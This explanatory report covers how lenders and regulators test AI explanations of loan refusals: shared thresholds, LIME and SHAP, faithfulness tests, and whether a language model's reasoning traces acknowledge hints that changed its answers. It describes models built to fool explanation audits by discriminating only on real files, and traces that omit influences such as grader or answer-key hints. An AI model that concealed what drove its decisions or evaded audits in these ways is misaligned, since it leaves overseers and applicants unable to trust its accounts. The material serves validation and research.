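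Firms can also change a bad test sooner than regulators can. OSFI published its draft of E-23 in November 2023, and the final guideline takes effect three and a half years later. US banks worked under the 2011 guidance for fifteen years. A lender that found its redraws unrealistic could replace them within weeks.

A poor test does more damage if everyone has to use it. For example, if a regulator had adopted the procedure that splits joint effects evenly, every lender with room for two reasons would have left the card balances out of the applicant's refusal notice. When lenders use different methods, she may learn from a second refusal what the first one omitted. Shared levels also give a firm that has passed the official test less reason to look for faults the test misses.

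### The case for a shared level

Finance Watch, which campaigns for finance to serve the public, told the FSB that customers, investors and regulators may struggle to detect errors and biases if firms cannot adequately explain AI-driven decisions. It warned that "without robust explainability requirements" such decisions could undermine confidence in the fairness of financial markets.

Even a careful firm can choose too low a level. A lender that counts only its own profits will stop reviewing too early, because it ignores the losses applicants avoid when a review corrects a wrong decision.

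Applicants can do little about this. They see an explanation only after a firm has refused them, and the notice does not mention the test the explanation passed. Even if it did, hardly anyone would choose a lender by how well it explains refusals, so spending more on explanations is unlikely to attract more customers.

The US regulators are right that the same model can carry different risks at two banks, but their point concerns risks to the banks. The man with no savings loses the same loan whichever firm refuses him. The FSB's suggestion that smaller firms may need to apply only some of the practices has a similar weakness. It may be reasonable for threats to the financial system, but a refusal from a small lender can harm an applicant as much as one from a large bank.

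Shared levels would also make supervision easier. If 20 banks each use their own testing method and report that their explanations meet a 95% threshold, a supervisor has to study all 20 methods before she can interpret the results.

### Middle courses

Banking has already had a similar dispute, over international rules that let banks use their own models to work out how much capital they need. Some banks' models produced much lower figures than others'. In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reported on an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the risk of the same borrowers. Differences in the banks' practices moved some capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer together. The Committee later withdrew the most advanced modelling options for some kinds of risk. It also introduced an output floor,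 under which a bank's own models may reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure on which its capital requirement is based, to no less than 72.5% of what the standard methods give.

The Committee could do this because all the banks were estimating the same quantities. For explanations, the first step would be a shared test, with each firm setting its own threshold. For one class of decision, such as unsecured personal loans, an authority would publish the method of redrawing, the number of redraws and the population to draw from. Firms A and B would then both report 88% for the explanation they share. Firm A would have to improve its notice or lower its threshold. If it lowered the threshold to 85%, the supervisor could see that and ask why. Limiting the test to one class of decision also answers much of Wang's objection to universal measures, because the claim being tested stays the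 same.

A shared test would not prevent a firm from choosing a very low threshold. Suppliers could also design explanations just to score well on the published redraws. To limit this, authorities could keep some of the test files secret and replace the others regularly. A tool like the one from Project Noor might let supervisors run the test themselves.

Another compromise is to set a floor for each risk tier and let firms choose their own levels above it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour matching requirements to how risky each use is, and note that firms already have to rate their models. They also suggest a stricter output floor for complex AI models that calculate capital. A floor of 90% for explanations of personal loan refusals would rule out the weakest practice and still let a cautious lender require 95% or 99%.

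Much would depend on who sorted the uses into tiers. Under SR 26-2, a bank may treat a model as immaterial based on its purpose and exposure, and it can measure exposure by portfolio size. A small-loan product could therefore be immaterial to a large bank even if it is very important to the people who are refused loans. If the bank did the sorting, it could avoid a demanding floor by putting the product in a low tier. An authority would need a common method based on harm to the applicant, and Canada's questionnaire shows that this is feasible. The authority should probably not copy Canada's deduction for safeguards, which can reduce applicants' right to an explanation without making the decision matter less to them.

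Floors have other drawbacks. A firm that now reaches 97% may let its explanations slip towards 90% once 90% is the official minimum. Some accurate models would fall below the floor, so the authority would also need a policy on waivers.

Publication requires the least agreement. Each firm would publish its test, its threshold and the share of its explanations that passed. Canadian government departments already have to publish the results of their impact assessments. Few applicants would read these figures, but consumer groups, journalists and rival firms might. One of them could notice that Firm A redraws its facts independently.

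However, publication alone could make matters worse. Firm A would publish 96% and Firm B 88% for the same explanation, so Firm B would look worse because it used the better test. Firm B could fix this most easily by switching to Firm A's method. Firms should therefore publish results from a shared test, or at least from both kinds of redraw.

The most promising approach is probably to agree on a test for one class of loan, have firms publish their results for a year or two, and then set a floor. An authority that set the floor first would have to guess what was achievable. An authority that waited for the results, though, would be tempted to set the floor just below what most firms already score. That would repeat, for a whole industry, the mistake of a lender that writes its threshold after seeing its results. The authority could avoid this by basing the floor on how many wrong declines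 reviewers find when they use notices with different scores.

It would need staff who could do such work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that training supervisors to understand firms' submissions is "no trivial task", because even readable models can be hard to follow and the methods for explaining black boxes are harder still.

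## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

A lender's model is too complicated to read, so a validator has to check its explanations by experiment. She changes an applicant's file or the model and checks whether the score and the explanation respond as they should. She first needs to know what the explanation software calculates, because two correct calculations can produce different reasons for the same decision.

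### How LIME computes an attribution

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* To explain one decision, LIME makes many copies of the file with some facts switched off and runs the model on each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME then fits a simple sum, g, that imitates the model's scores, f, by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is a copy and π(z) is how much it counts. The coefficients in g are the attribution.

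Suppose LIME tries every combination of the four facts about the applicant with the misreported card balances. The late payment always adds 3 to her risk score and the inquiries always add 2.5, so LIME reports those figures. High balances add 4 if the copy also has a short history, and nothing otherwise. If all copies count equally, half of them have the short history, and LIME gives the balances 4 × 0.5 = 2. If each switched-off fact cuts a copy's weight to a quarter, copies with the short history hold 80% of the weight, and the balances get 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The short history gets the same figure as the balances in both cases. The user's choice of weighting therefore determines whether the late payment and inquiries rank highest, or the balances and short history do.

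Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model is highly irregular even close to the file, there may be no simple sum that describes it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the user the result.

### How SHAP computes an attribution

SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for dividing up what a group has earned together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, imagine revealing the facts in a file one at a time, recording how far each one moves the model's average score, and averaging over every possible order. For fact i out of n, the result is

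φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts. The term v(S) is the model's average score for someone who knows only the facts in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those facts come before i.

With two facts there are only two orders. The applicant's late payment and inquiries add their points separately, so we can leave them out and divide the joint effect between her short history and her balances. If each fact is as likely to be present as absent, the joint effect averages 1 when neither fact is known, 2 when one is known and 4 when both are. The short history gets

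½ × (2 − 1) + ½ × (4 − 2) = 1.5

and so do the balances. Together they get 3, the difference between the applicant's 4 and the average of 1.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only these values have all three of the following properties. The values add up to the difference between the file's score and the average score. A missing fact has a value of 0. If the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is in the file, that fact's value does not fall. But the proof assumes v has already been chosen, and someone has to decide how to fill in the unknown facts. If the lender compares the applicant with a file that has none of the four facts, the joint effect is 0 until both are known, and each gets 2.

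| Method | Late payment | Inquiries | Short history | High balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, copies count equally | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| LIME, close copies count for more | 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| SHAP, compared with a file with none of the four | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| SHAP, compared with the average file | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every row is calculated correctly from the same model. A notice with room for two reasons would leave out the balances if the lender used the first or third row, and include them if it used the second. In the fourth row, three reasons tie and the inquiries come last.

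### Removing the cited facts, then keeping only those

The validator's first two tests come from research on text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) published *ERASER*, a set of datasets for testing models that quote the words behind their outputs. They measure comprehensiveness as the model's score on the full input minus its score without the quoted words, and sufficiency as its score on the full input minus its score on the quoted words alone. According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly given the name, low sufficiency.

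Suppose the model gives another applicant a decline score of 0.80, and the explanation cites three facts. Without those three the score is 0.35, and with only those three it is 0.74:

- Removal: 0.80 − 0.35 = 0.45
- Retention: 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06

The three facts account for most of the score, and the rest of the file adds little. The validator should also remove three facts at random a few dozen times. If the score usually falls by 0.40, the 0.45 drop is weak evidence that these three facts matter more than others.

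The score can fall only slightly after removal even when the explanation is good. If the file lists both card balances and total debt, the model may still have most of the information after the validator removes the balances. Retention is less vulnerable to this problem. It is similar to the lender's redraw test, which counts how often the decision stands instead of measuring how far the score moves.

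Both results depend on what "removing" a fact means. The validator could mark it as absent or redraw it from other files. For the applicant with the misreported balances, whose full risk score is 9.5, the choice decides which pair of reasons does better:

| How the validator removes facts | Cited facts | Fall without them | Fall with only them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks them absent | Late payment, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
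| Marks them absent | Short history, high balances | 4 | 5.5 |
| Redraws them | Late payment, inquiries | 2.75 | 3 |
| Redraws them | Short history, high balances | 3 | 2.75 |

The misleading two-reason notice scores better on both tests if she marks facts absent, but slightly worse on both if she redraws them. Published measures can conflict too. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites a study that measured the share of important words someone must remove to flip the decision. The explanations that did best on that measure could have the worst sufficiency.

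### Unrealistic files and retraining

Removing facts often produces a file that no applicant could have. A lender's model was never trained on an application with no income field, or one with a two-month credit history and a twenty-year-old mortgage. The score may change because the file is unlike the training data, even if the missing fact didn't matter.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a remedy called remove and retrain. Researchers use an explanation method to rank the features in every training and test case, delete the highest-ranked ones, train a new model on what is left, and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the method is good, deleting those features should reduce accuracy more than deleting features at random. Many popular methods did no better than random.

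Later papers argued that the test itself caused part of this result. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) points out that the test measures the new model's accuracy, not the original's. The new model can also learn from information that the original did not use. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) identifies another source of error. Suppose a patch of fur in a photograph is some evidence for a cat but stronger evidence for a dog. A correct attribution can give the patch a negative score for "cat", so the patch remains when researchers delete the highest-scoring parts of the image. The new model then learns to recognise cats from the patch, and the explanation method is rated poorly even though its attribution was correct.

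Cai and colleagues instead keep the highest-ranked features and delete the rest. They also adjust only the final layer of the existing model, so the result stays closer to the model being tested. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, their method was 100 times faster than full retraining.

Such tests could help the lender choose between LIME and SHAP. But they evaluate a method across a whole dataset, so they can't establish whether one applicant's notice is right. The validator has to check her notice using realistic redraws of her file.

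### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the highlighted images before and after. Images from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, showed no change in any network tested. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using any model. Images from plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, did change, so that method passed the test.

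Whether some methods passed depended on how closely people examined the explanations. With Integrated Gradients, a relative of SHAP, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction, became meaningless almost immediately.

Three years later, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passed these checks depended on the task. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object for the trained model and gave a visibly different result for one with random weights. A failure may therefore be due to the test images, so a validator should include cases in which a good explanation would have to change.

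The lender can run this test easily by scrambling the model's weights, or training a copy on shuffled repayment records, and then running the explanation software again. A program that writes plausible letters from the applicant's file alone would produce the same letter and fail. But passing proves little, because software that reversed the sign of every SHAP value would still produce output that depends on the model, and so would pass too.

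### Small changes to the file

The validator should next run the software twice on the same file. LIME normally uses a random sample of copies, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this randomness is one source of uncertainty in its explanations. If the top reasons differ between the two runs, further testing is pointless until the lender increases the sample.

Then she changes the file slightly, for instance by adding £20 to the applicant's income. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), citing 2018 work by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, reports that nearly identical inputs can get dramatically different explanations even when the prediction stays the same. An applicant who applied again a day later could therefore get different reasons for the same decision.

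Similar applicants can get different explanations even when the explanation software is working correctly. If the model adds a penalty once balances pass 80% of the limit, applicants at 79.9% and 80.1% should get different explanations. The validator therefore needs to check the scores as well. An explanation is suspect if its reasons change while the score hardly moves. If both change sharply, the explanation may be accurately describing an erratic model, and the lender should investigate the model. Explanations can also be perfectly stable and still be poor, as when every letter cites unstable employment.

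### Comparing methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one explanation method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy appeared as a reason for the denial in one explanation and as a reason against it in another.

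Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. They compared the top features, their order and their signs instead. The simplest measure Krishna and colleagues built from this is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the table of LIME and SHAP values above, the two rows share none of their top two facts, so their feature agreement for k = 2 is 0.

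A second group of 24 data scientists had to choose between pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of their responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. That might make the lender's work easier, but two methods with the same bias can agree on a wrong answer. In the same table, LIME with equal weights and SHAP with an empty file agree perfectly, and both lead to the notice that omits the card balances.

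Some disagreement is unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated. Suppose card balances and total debt carry almost the same information, and the lender retrains its model every month. One month's model may rely on the balances and the next month's on the debt, with equal accuracy. A faithful ranking would then have to change the order of the two features, a stable one would have to keep it, and a complete one couldn't rank them as tied. The lender could at least tell the validator which reasons changed rank when it last retrained the model.

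### Models built to fool the software

LIME and SHAP run the model on altered files, which a dishonest firm can exploit. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that first classify each file as real or altered, then apply a discriminatory rule if it looks real and a harmless one otherwise.

On a German credit dataset, the discriminating part of the model decided by gender alone, and the harmless part decided by the loan rate as a share of income. LIME ranked the harmless feature as the most important for 91% of the test applicants, and SHAP did so for 85%. On real files, the models built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the openly discriminating ones. The German model built to fool SHAP matched only 80% of the time, so the firm would have had to discriminate less to hide what it was doing.

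In another experiment, on criminal-justice data, both methods identified race as the main factor when the model could not distinguish altered files from real ones. Making the altered files realistic is therefore a defence. A validator who changed only the gender in real credit files would probably have exposed the German model, since such files still look real.

A firm may not need a trick, since it already chooses which of several true explanations to send. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that this choice gives the firm enough freedom to find one that nobody can contest. A lender that did not want questions about its balance data could use LIME with equal weights and truthfully say that it had followed a standard method. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) attributes the gap between explanation and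 model to studying the model only from outside. It argues that such an audit can't certify that a model is fair, and that auditors should inspect the model's weights directly or firms should use models that people can read.

### What an attribution cannot settle

Even if the firm is honest and the calculations are exact, an attribution may not show an applicant what would improve her score. Suppose a model uses only income to calculate a decline score. SHAP values must add up to the applicant's score minus the average score, so income gets the whole difference. If her score is 0.80 and the average is 0.40, income gets 0.40. Earning £1,000 more could lower her score to 0.75 under one such model but raise it to 0.85 under another with the same average. Income's attribution is 0.40 under both models, so she cannot learn from it whether a higher income would help.

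Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the score minus the average, and linear, meaning that if the model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets what it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Someone who sees only the attribution has to decide between two possible behaviours near the file, such as "more income helps" and "more income hurts". Call her chance of recognising the first behaviour her sensitivity and her chance of recognising the second her specificity, each for the least favourable model. Then

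specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip achieves equality, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The proof assumes that the model could compute almost any function, as a neural network could. It does not apply to linear models, or to simple yes-or-no facts like the four in the table. It also does not apply when a lender forces its model never to penalise higher income, since everyone then knows the direction of income's effect in advance.

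Explanation methods might do better on real models than the theorem implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods did about as well as guessing on images.

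An alternative is to run the model repeatedly. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect over 90% of the cases in which the model was sensitive to small changes, with no false alarms. This result assumes a known limit on how fast the model's output can change as its inputs change. If the lender only wants to know whether £1,000 more would have helped this applicant, it needs a single run.

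### When a reader can deduce nothing

Bilodeau and colleagues showed that some methods fail at some tasks. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether an explanation gives its reader any information about the model.

Before reading the explanation, a person knows the model's output for one file and perhaps something about the type of model. Many models fit that knowledge, and the explanation rules out those that would have led to a different explanation. If it rules out none, it is trivial. "The model declined you because it declined you" is perfectly faithful but trivial. An invented letter is also trivial, because it would be the same whichever model made the decision.

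An explanation must also do more than rule out a few odd models. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than the original set. They measure flexibility by how well the group can match random labels on a sample of other files, a measure called Rademacher complexity. If the remaining models can still produce any pattern of decisions on the other files, the reader has learned nothing she can use.

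The proofs take a sample of other files, assign them arbitrary decisions, and construct a model that matches all of those decisions and still yields the given explanation. For a gradient, changing the model in a tiny area around the applicant is enough. SHAP values depend on much more of the model, but only through its overall average and its outputs on files that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A decision tree with unlimited branches can treat those files separately from the sample.

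| Explanation | Not informative for | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth model | The slope is limited and changes slowly |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | The depth is limited |
| Anchor that holds in less than 100% of cases | Trees of any depth | The depth is limited |
| Counterfactual that gives one file with the other outcome | Trees of any depth, any smooth model | The depth is limited |

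Günther and colleagues conclude that readers can deduce nothing concrete from an explanation unless the developer assures them that the model is simple or the explanation is locally stable. More explanations of the same kind would not help. They already assume that the developer is honest and the calculations are perfect, so better software would not solve the problem. They find it hard to imagine that these methods, in their current form, could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

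Günther and colleagues point out that explanation methods work by running the model on other files, and that nobody could judge an explanation in complete isolation. They are answering the objection that an explanation is supposed to account for a single decision, not to show how the model treats other files.

The lender's requirement that the stated facts lead to a decline in at least 95% of redraws is useful despite the anchor result. The proof of that result lets someone choose the model after seeing which files are in the sample, so they can always place any files that contradict the explanation in the remaining 5%. The lender's model, however, is fixed before the next applicant applies. If that applicant resembles the files in the redraws and shares the stated facts, her chance of a decline is at least 95%. The reviewer can use that figure but can't tell which applicants are the exceptions.

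### Stronger explanations and simpler models

Günther and colleagues also describe ways out. A developer can add a guarantee of local stability. For every two files x and y within a distance r of the applicant's, the explanations E may differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the files:

‖E(x) − E(y)‖ ≤ δ ‖x − y‖.

A gradient with this guarantee is provably informative for any smooth model with a known limit on its slope, but knowing the limit is not enough without the guarantee.

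A developer can also make a claim about every file in a region. An anchor that holds in 100% of cases is informative however complex the model is, provided it covers a meaningful share of files. The applicant's short history, high balances and late payment together make such an anchor. A counterfactual is similarly informative if the lender guarantees that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Ordinary software can't guarantee this because it stops at the first nearby approval it finds. For large models, proving a claim about every file in a region can take an impractical amount of computing, and a validator who only samples the region can miss a small cluster of exceptions.

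Günther and colleagues give no cut-off for how simple a model has to be, because they cannot yet measure how much an explanation reveals. They note that some accurate image classifiers have quite smooth outputs, so requiring simplicity might reduce accuracy less than it seems to.

The other option is a model that people can read. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation means challenging a different system's approximation, not the model itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building language models to be interpretable from the start. It accepts that after-the-fact methods can succeed, but says they offer no guarantees because developers did not train the model to support them.

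If the lender published the points behind the applicant's score, nobody would need LIME to find out what the model does. Someone would still have to choose which two reasons to put in a short notice, but anyone could compare the notice with the points and criticize the choice.

### Whether these methods can reveal a wrong decision

All these tests compare the explanation with the model. Oh and Jin point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) that a model can predict well, and an explanation can describe it faithfully, even if the model doesn't work the way the world does. A faithful explanation can therefore expose a mistaken decline only if someone recognises the mistake.

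An explanation is easiest to test when the reason it gives is absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of new examples correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. In the training data, 99% of the messages with that word belonged to the atheism group.

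Recent experiments have also applied explanation methods to problems the researchers already knew about. *Learn to Rank* (2026) added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses, and the model learned to rely on it. The attribution method at first highlighted ordinary features of the photographs, then shifted towards the circle after up to five rounds of adjusting the method to the altered model. The researchers knew to look for the circle because they had added it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to the mistakes of a program that detects harmful content, looking for recurring failures. This is useful for repairing a model, but the researchers had the correct labels, so they knew which outputs were mistakes before they looked at any explanation.

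The lender has no such labels for its declines. If its model relied on something absurd, such as the file number, an attribution could reveal that. But the model may also decline an applicant with an accurate file for a sensible reason, such as a late payment, when she would have repaid the loan. The explanation for her decline would look like the explanations for applicants the lender was right to decline. The lender needs evidence from outside the model, such as the repayment records of similar borrowers, to identify applicants like her.

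## Testing a language model's account of its own reasoning

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads each application, writes a few paragraphs of reasoning, makes a decision and then lists its main reasons. The lender no longer needs LIME or SHAP to get an explanation, because the model supplies both a reasoning trace before the decision and stated reasons after it.

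Both are outputs, like the decision itself, and neither is guaranteed to match the computation behind it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked to add 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. Researchers who examined its internal computation found that it had also used something like a memorised table of approximate sums, which its explanation left out.

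Many researchers rely on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on reasoning traces from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of what the model did, for example because someone diagnosed the model's errors by reading it. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Whether the model needs its trace

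A language model takes its own earlier words into account when it generates the next one, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. But it can also settle on an answer at the start and then write a justification. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes the two by how the relevant information in the question reaches the answer. In faithful reasoning it passes through the written reasoning, or trace, whereas in a rationalisation it reaches the answer directly. The trace can look just as convincing in either case. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls the rationalised kind of trace decorative and the faithful kind load-bearing.

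Since reading a trace doesn't reveal which kind it is, researchers interfere with it:

- They stop the model partway and make it answer at once. If the answer is already the final one, the model probably did not need the rest of the trace.
- They delete a step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a trace for the square root of 144. Without the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answered 12.
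- They insert a mistake and let the model continue. If the mistake leads it to a different answer, the answer depends on the trace.

The lender could stop its model's reasoning after the first sentence on 1,000 files and have it decide then. If 900 of those early decisions matched the final ones, the rest of the reasoning might still be accurate, but it would seldom have affected the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative" because the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

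These tests have the same weaknesses as removing facts from a file. When researchers delete a step, the model may reach the answer another way, and the edited trace is text the model would not have written.

Models sometimes rely on only part of the reasoning they write. In another of Barez and colleagues' examples, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the long side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without mentioning the mistake, and gets the right answer of 30. A reader who followed the written steps would learn the right method but get 33.

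*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises work finding that a model's answers depend more on its trace when the problem requires a lot of computation and when the model has been trained specifically to reason. Larger models without such training tend to reach answers without relying on their traces, so the lender cannot assume that a bigger model gives a more accurate account of its reasoning. It should also expect less from traces about loans than from traces about long proofs, because a capable model can probably weigh a late payment against a short credit history without writing anything down.

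### Adding a hint

The main experiment on traces goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces acknowledge that the hint influenced the answer.

The result is a rate:

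acknowledgement rate = traces that acknowledge the hint / answers that the hint changed.

In one version, Turpin and colleagues hinted at an answer by including worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues report that the traces contained detailed reasons for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

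Developers had not trained those models to write long traces before answering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test two models that had this training. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

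Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the model openly relied on the hint in each trace. Overall, it did in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

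The type of hint mattered a good deal. The last column below comes from a second way of judging the same traces, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| What the hint said about the wrong answer | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
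| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags around the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, but it changed too few answers to compare.

The models least often mentioned pressure to be consistent and pressure to defer to an expert. A loan file may well contain both, in the form of an earlier refusal of the same applicant and a branch manager's opinion of her.

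For the professor hint, the rate was either 53.9% or 97.3%, depending on the judge. A keyword search would count a trace that mentions the professor even if it then describes the answer as reached independently, but Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint. A lender that requires traces therefore has to define what counts as acknowledging an influence.

Rates from different studies are even harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in one by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap between 39% and 74.8% to blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. The higher figure is not evidence that traces have become more faithful since 2025.

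Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for the keywords. About 87.5% of the traces contained them, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though nobody had asked the models to list their influences in the final answer, and a short answer leaves out most things. Either way, a lender that keeps only the final answer and discards the trace loses most of the acknowledgements.

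### What the rate proves

A low rate proves that a trace can omit something that changed the decision. The practical question is how much the lender learns when a trace *doesn't* mention an improper influence. Imagine that a branch manager's note sways 100 of 1,000 decisions, and that traces never blame the note when it had no effect:

| Share of swayed decisions whose trace mentions the note | Swayed decisions among the remaining traces |
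|---|---|
| 90% | 10 of 910 (1.1%) |
| 70% | 30 of 930 (3.2%) |
| 25% | 75 of 975 (7.7%) |
| 2% | 98 of 998 (9.8%) |

Before reading any traces, the lender would put the chance at 10%. A trace that doesn't mention the note reduces that chance by about two-thirds if the rate is 70%, but hardly changes it if the rate is 2%.

A low rate doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is false, or that the model is hiding anything on purpose. The experiment itself may also account for part of the low rate. Some models give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a few answers will switch to the hinted one by chance, and their traces can't be expected to acknowledge a hint that didn't influence them. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted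 answer. The lender could also rerun its files without the hint and count how many decisions change anyway.

The conclusion also depends on the kind of hint tested. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the lender tested only misleading notes, it could measure a high acknowledgment rate in a model that seldom mentions helpful ones.

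A high rate likewise doesn't guarantee that the other steps in the trace affected the answer or that the trace includes every other important factor, as Barez and colleagues point out. A trace could mention every planted note and still omit the applicant's postal code, even if the postal code affected the answer.

Traces can also be unfaithful without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. A model sometimes answered yes to both. The lender could similarly ask whether one applicant is riskier than another, then swap their names and ask again. If the model said yes both times, the two traces could not both be right, and neither would be likely to mention a tendency to say yes. *Would this change your answer?* also found traces that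 contained no false statements but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's action from them.

### Testing the reasons a model cites

A hint experiment tests one influence that the researcher chose. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the reasons that the model itself gives. The researchers, who all work at the US bank BNY, used two tasks. In the first, which resembles the lender's, a language model reads 18 facts about an invented client, recommends one of 13 financial advisers and names the three facts that influenced it most. In the second, a model rates how risky a prompt is on a scale from 1 to 5 and names the three most important kinds of risk in it.

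They then test each fact in two ways. To measure necessity, they change only that fact, usually to the most different valid value, and rerun the model three times. The score is the share of reruns in which the recommendation changes. To measure sufficiency, they keep that fact, replace the client's other 17 facts with "unknown" and rerun the model three times. This score is the share of reruns in which the recommendation stays the same. For prompts, they delete the risky passages instead of replacing them.

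Across eight models and model settings from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the necessity scores for the adviser task averaged:

| Fact | Necessity |
|---|---|
| Cited first | 0.731 |
| Cited second | 0.583 |
| Cited third | 0.482 |
| Strongest fact the model did not cite | 0.698 |

The order of the reasons therefore contains some information, but the models often left out a fact that mattered almost as much as their first reason. In 57.6% of responses, at least one uncited fact had a higher necessity score than the weakest cited fact. The same was true of sufficiency scores in 58.1% of responses, and the strongest uncited fact had an average sufficiency score of 0.492, higher than the average for facts cited first, second or third. In the prompt task, these rates were 25.8% for necessity and 8.9% for sufficiency.

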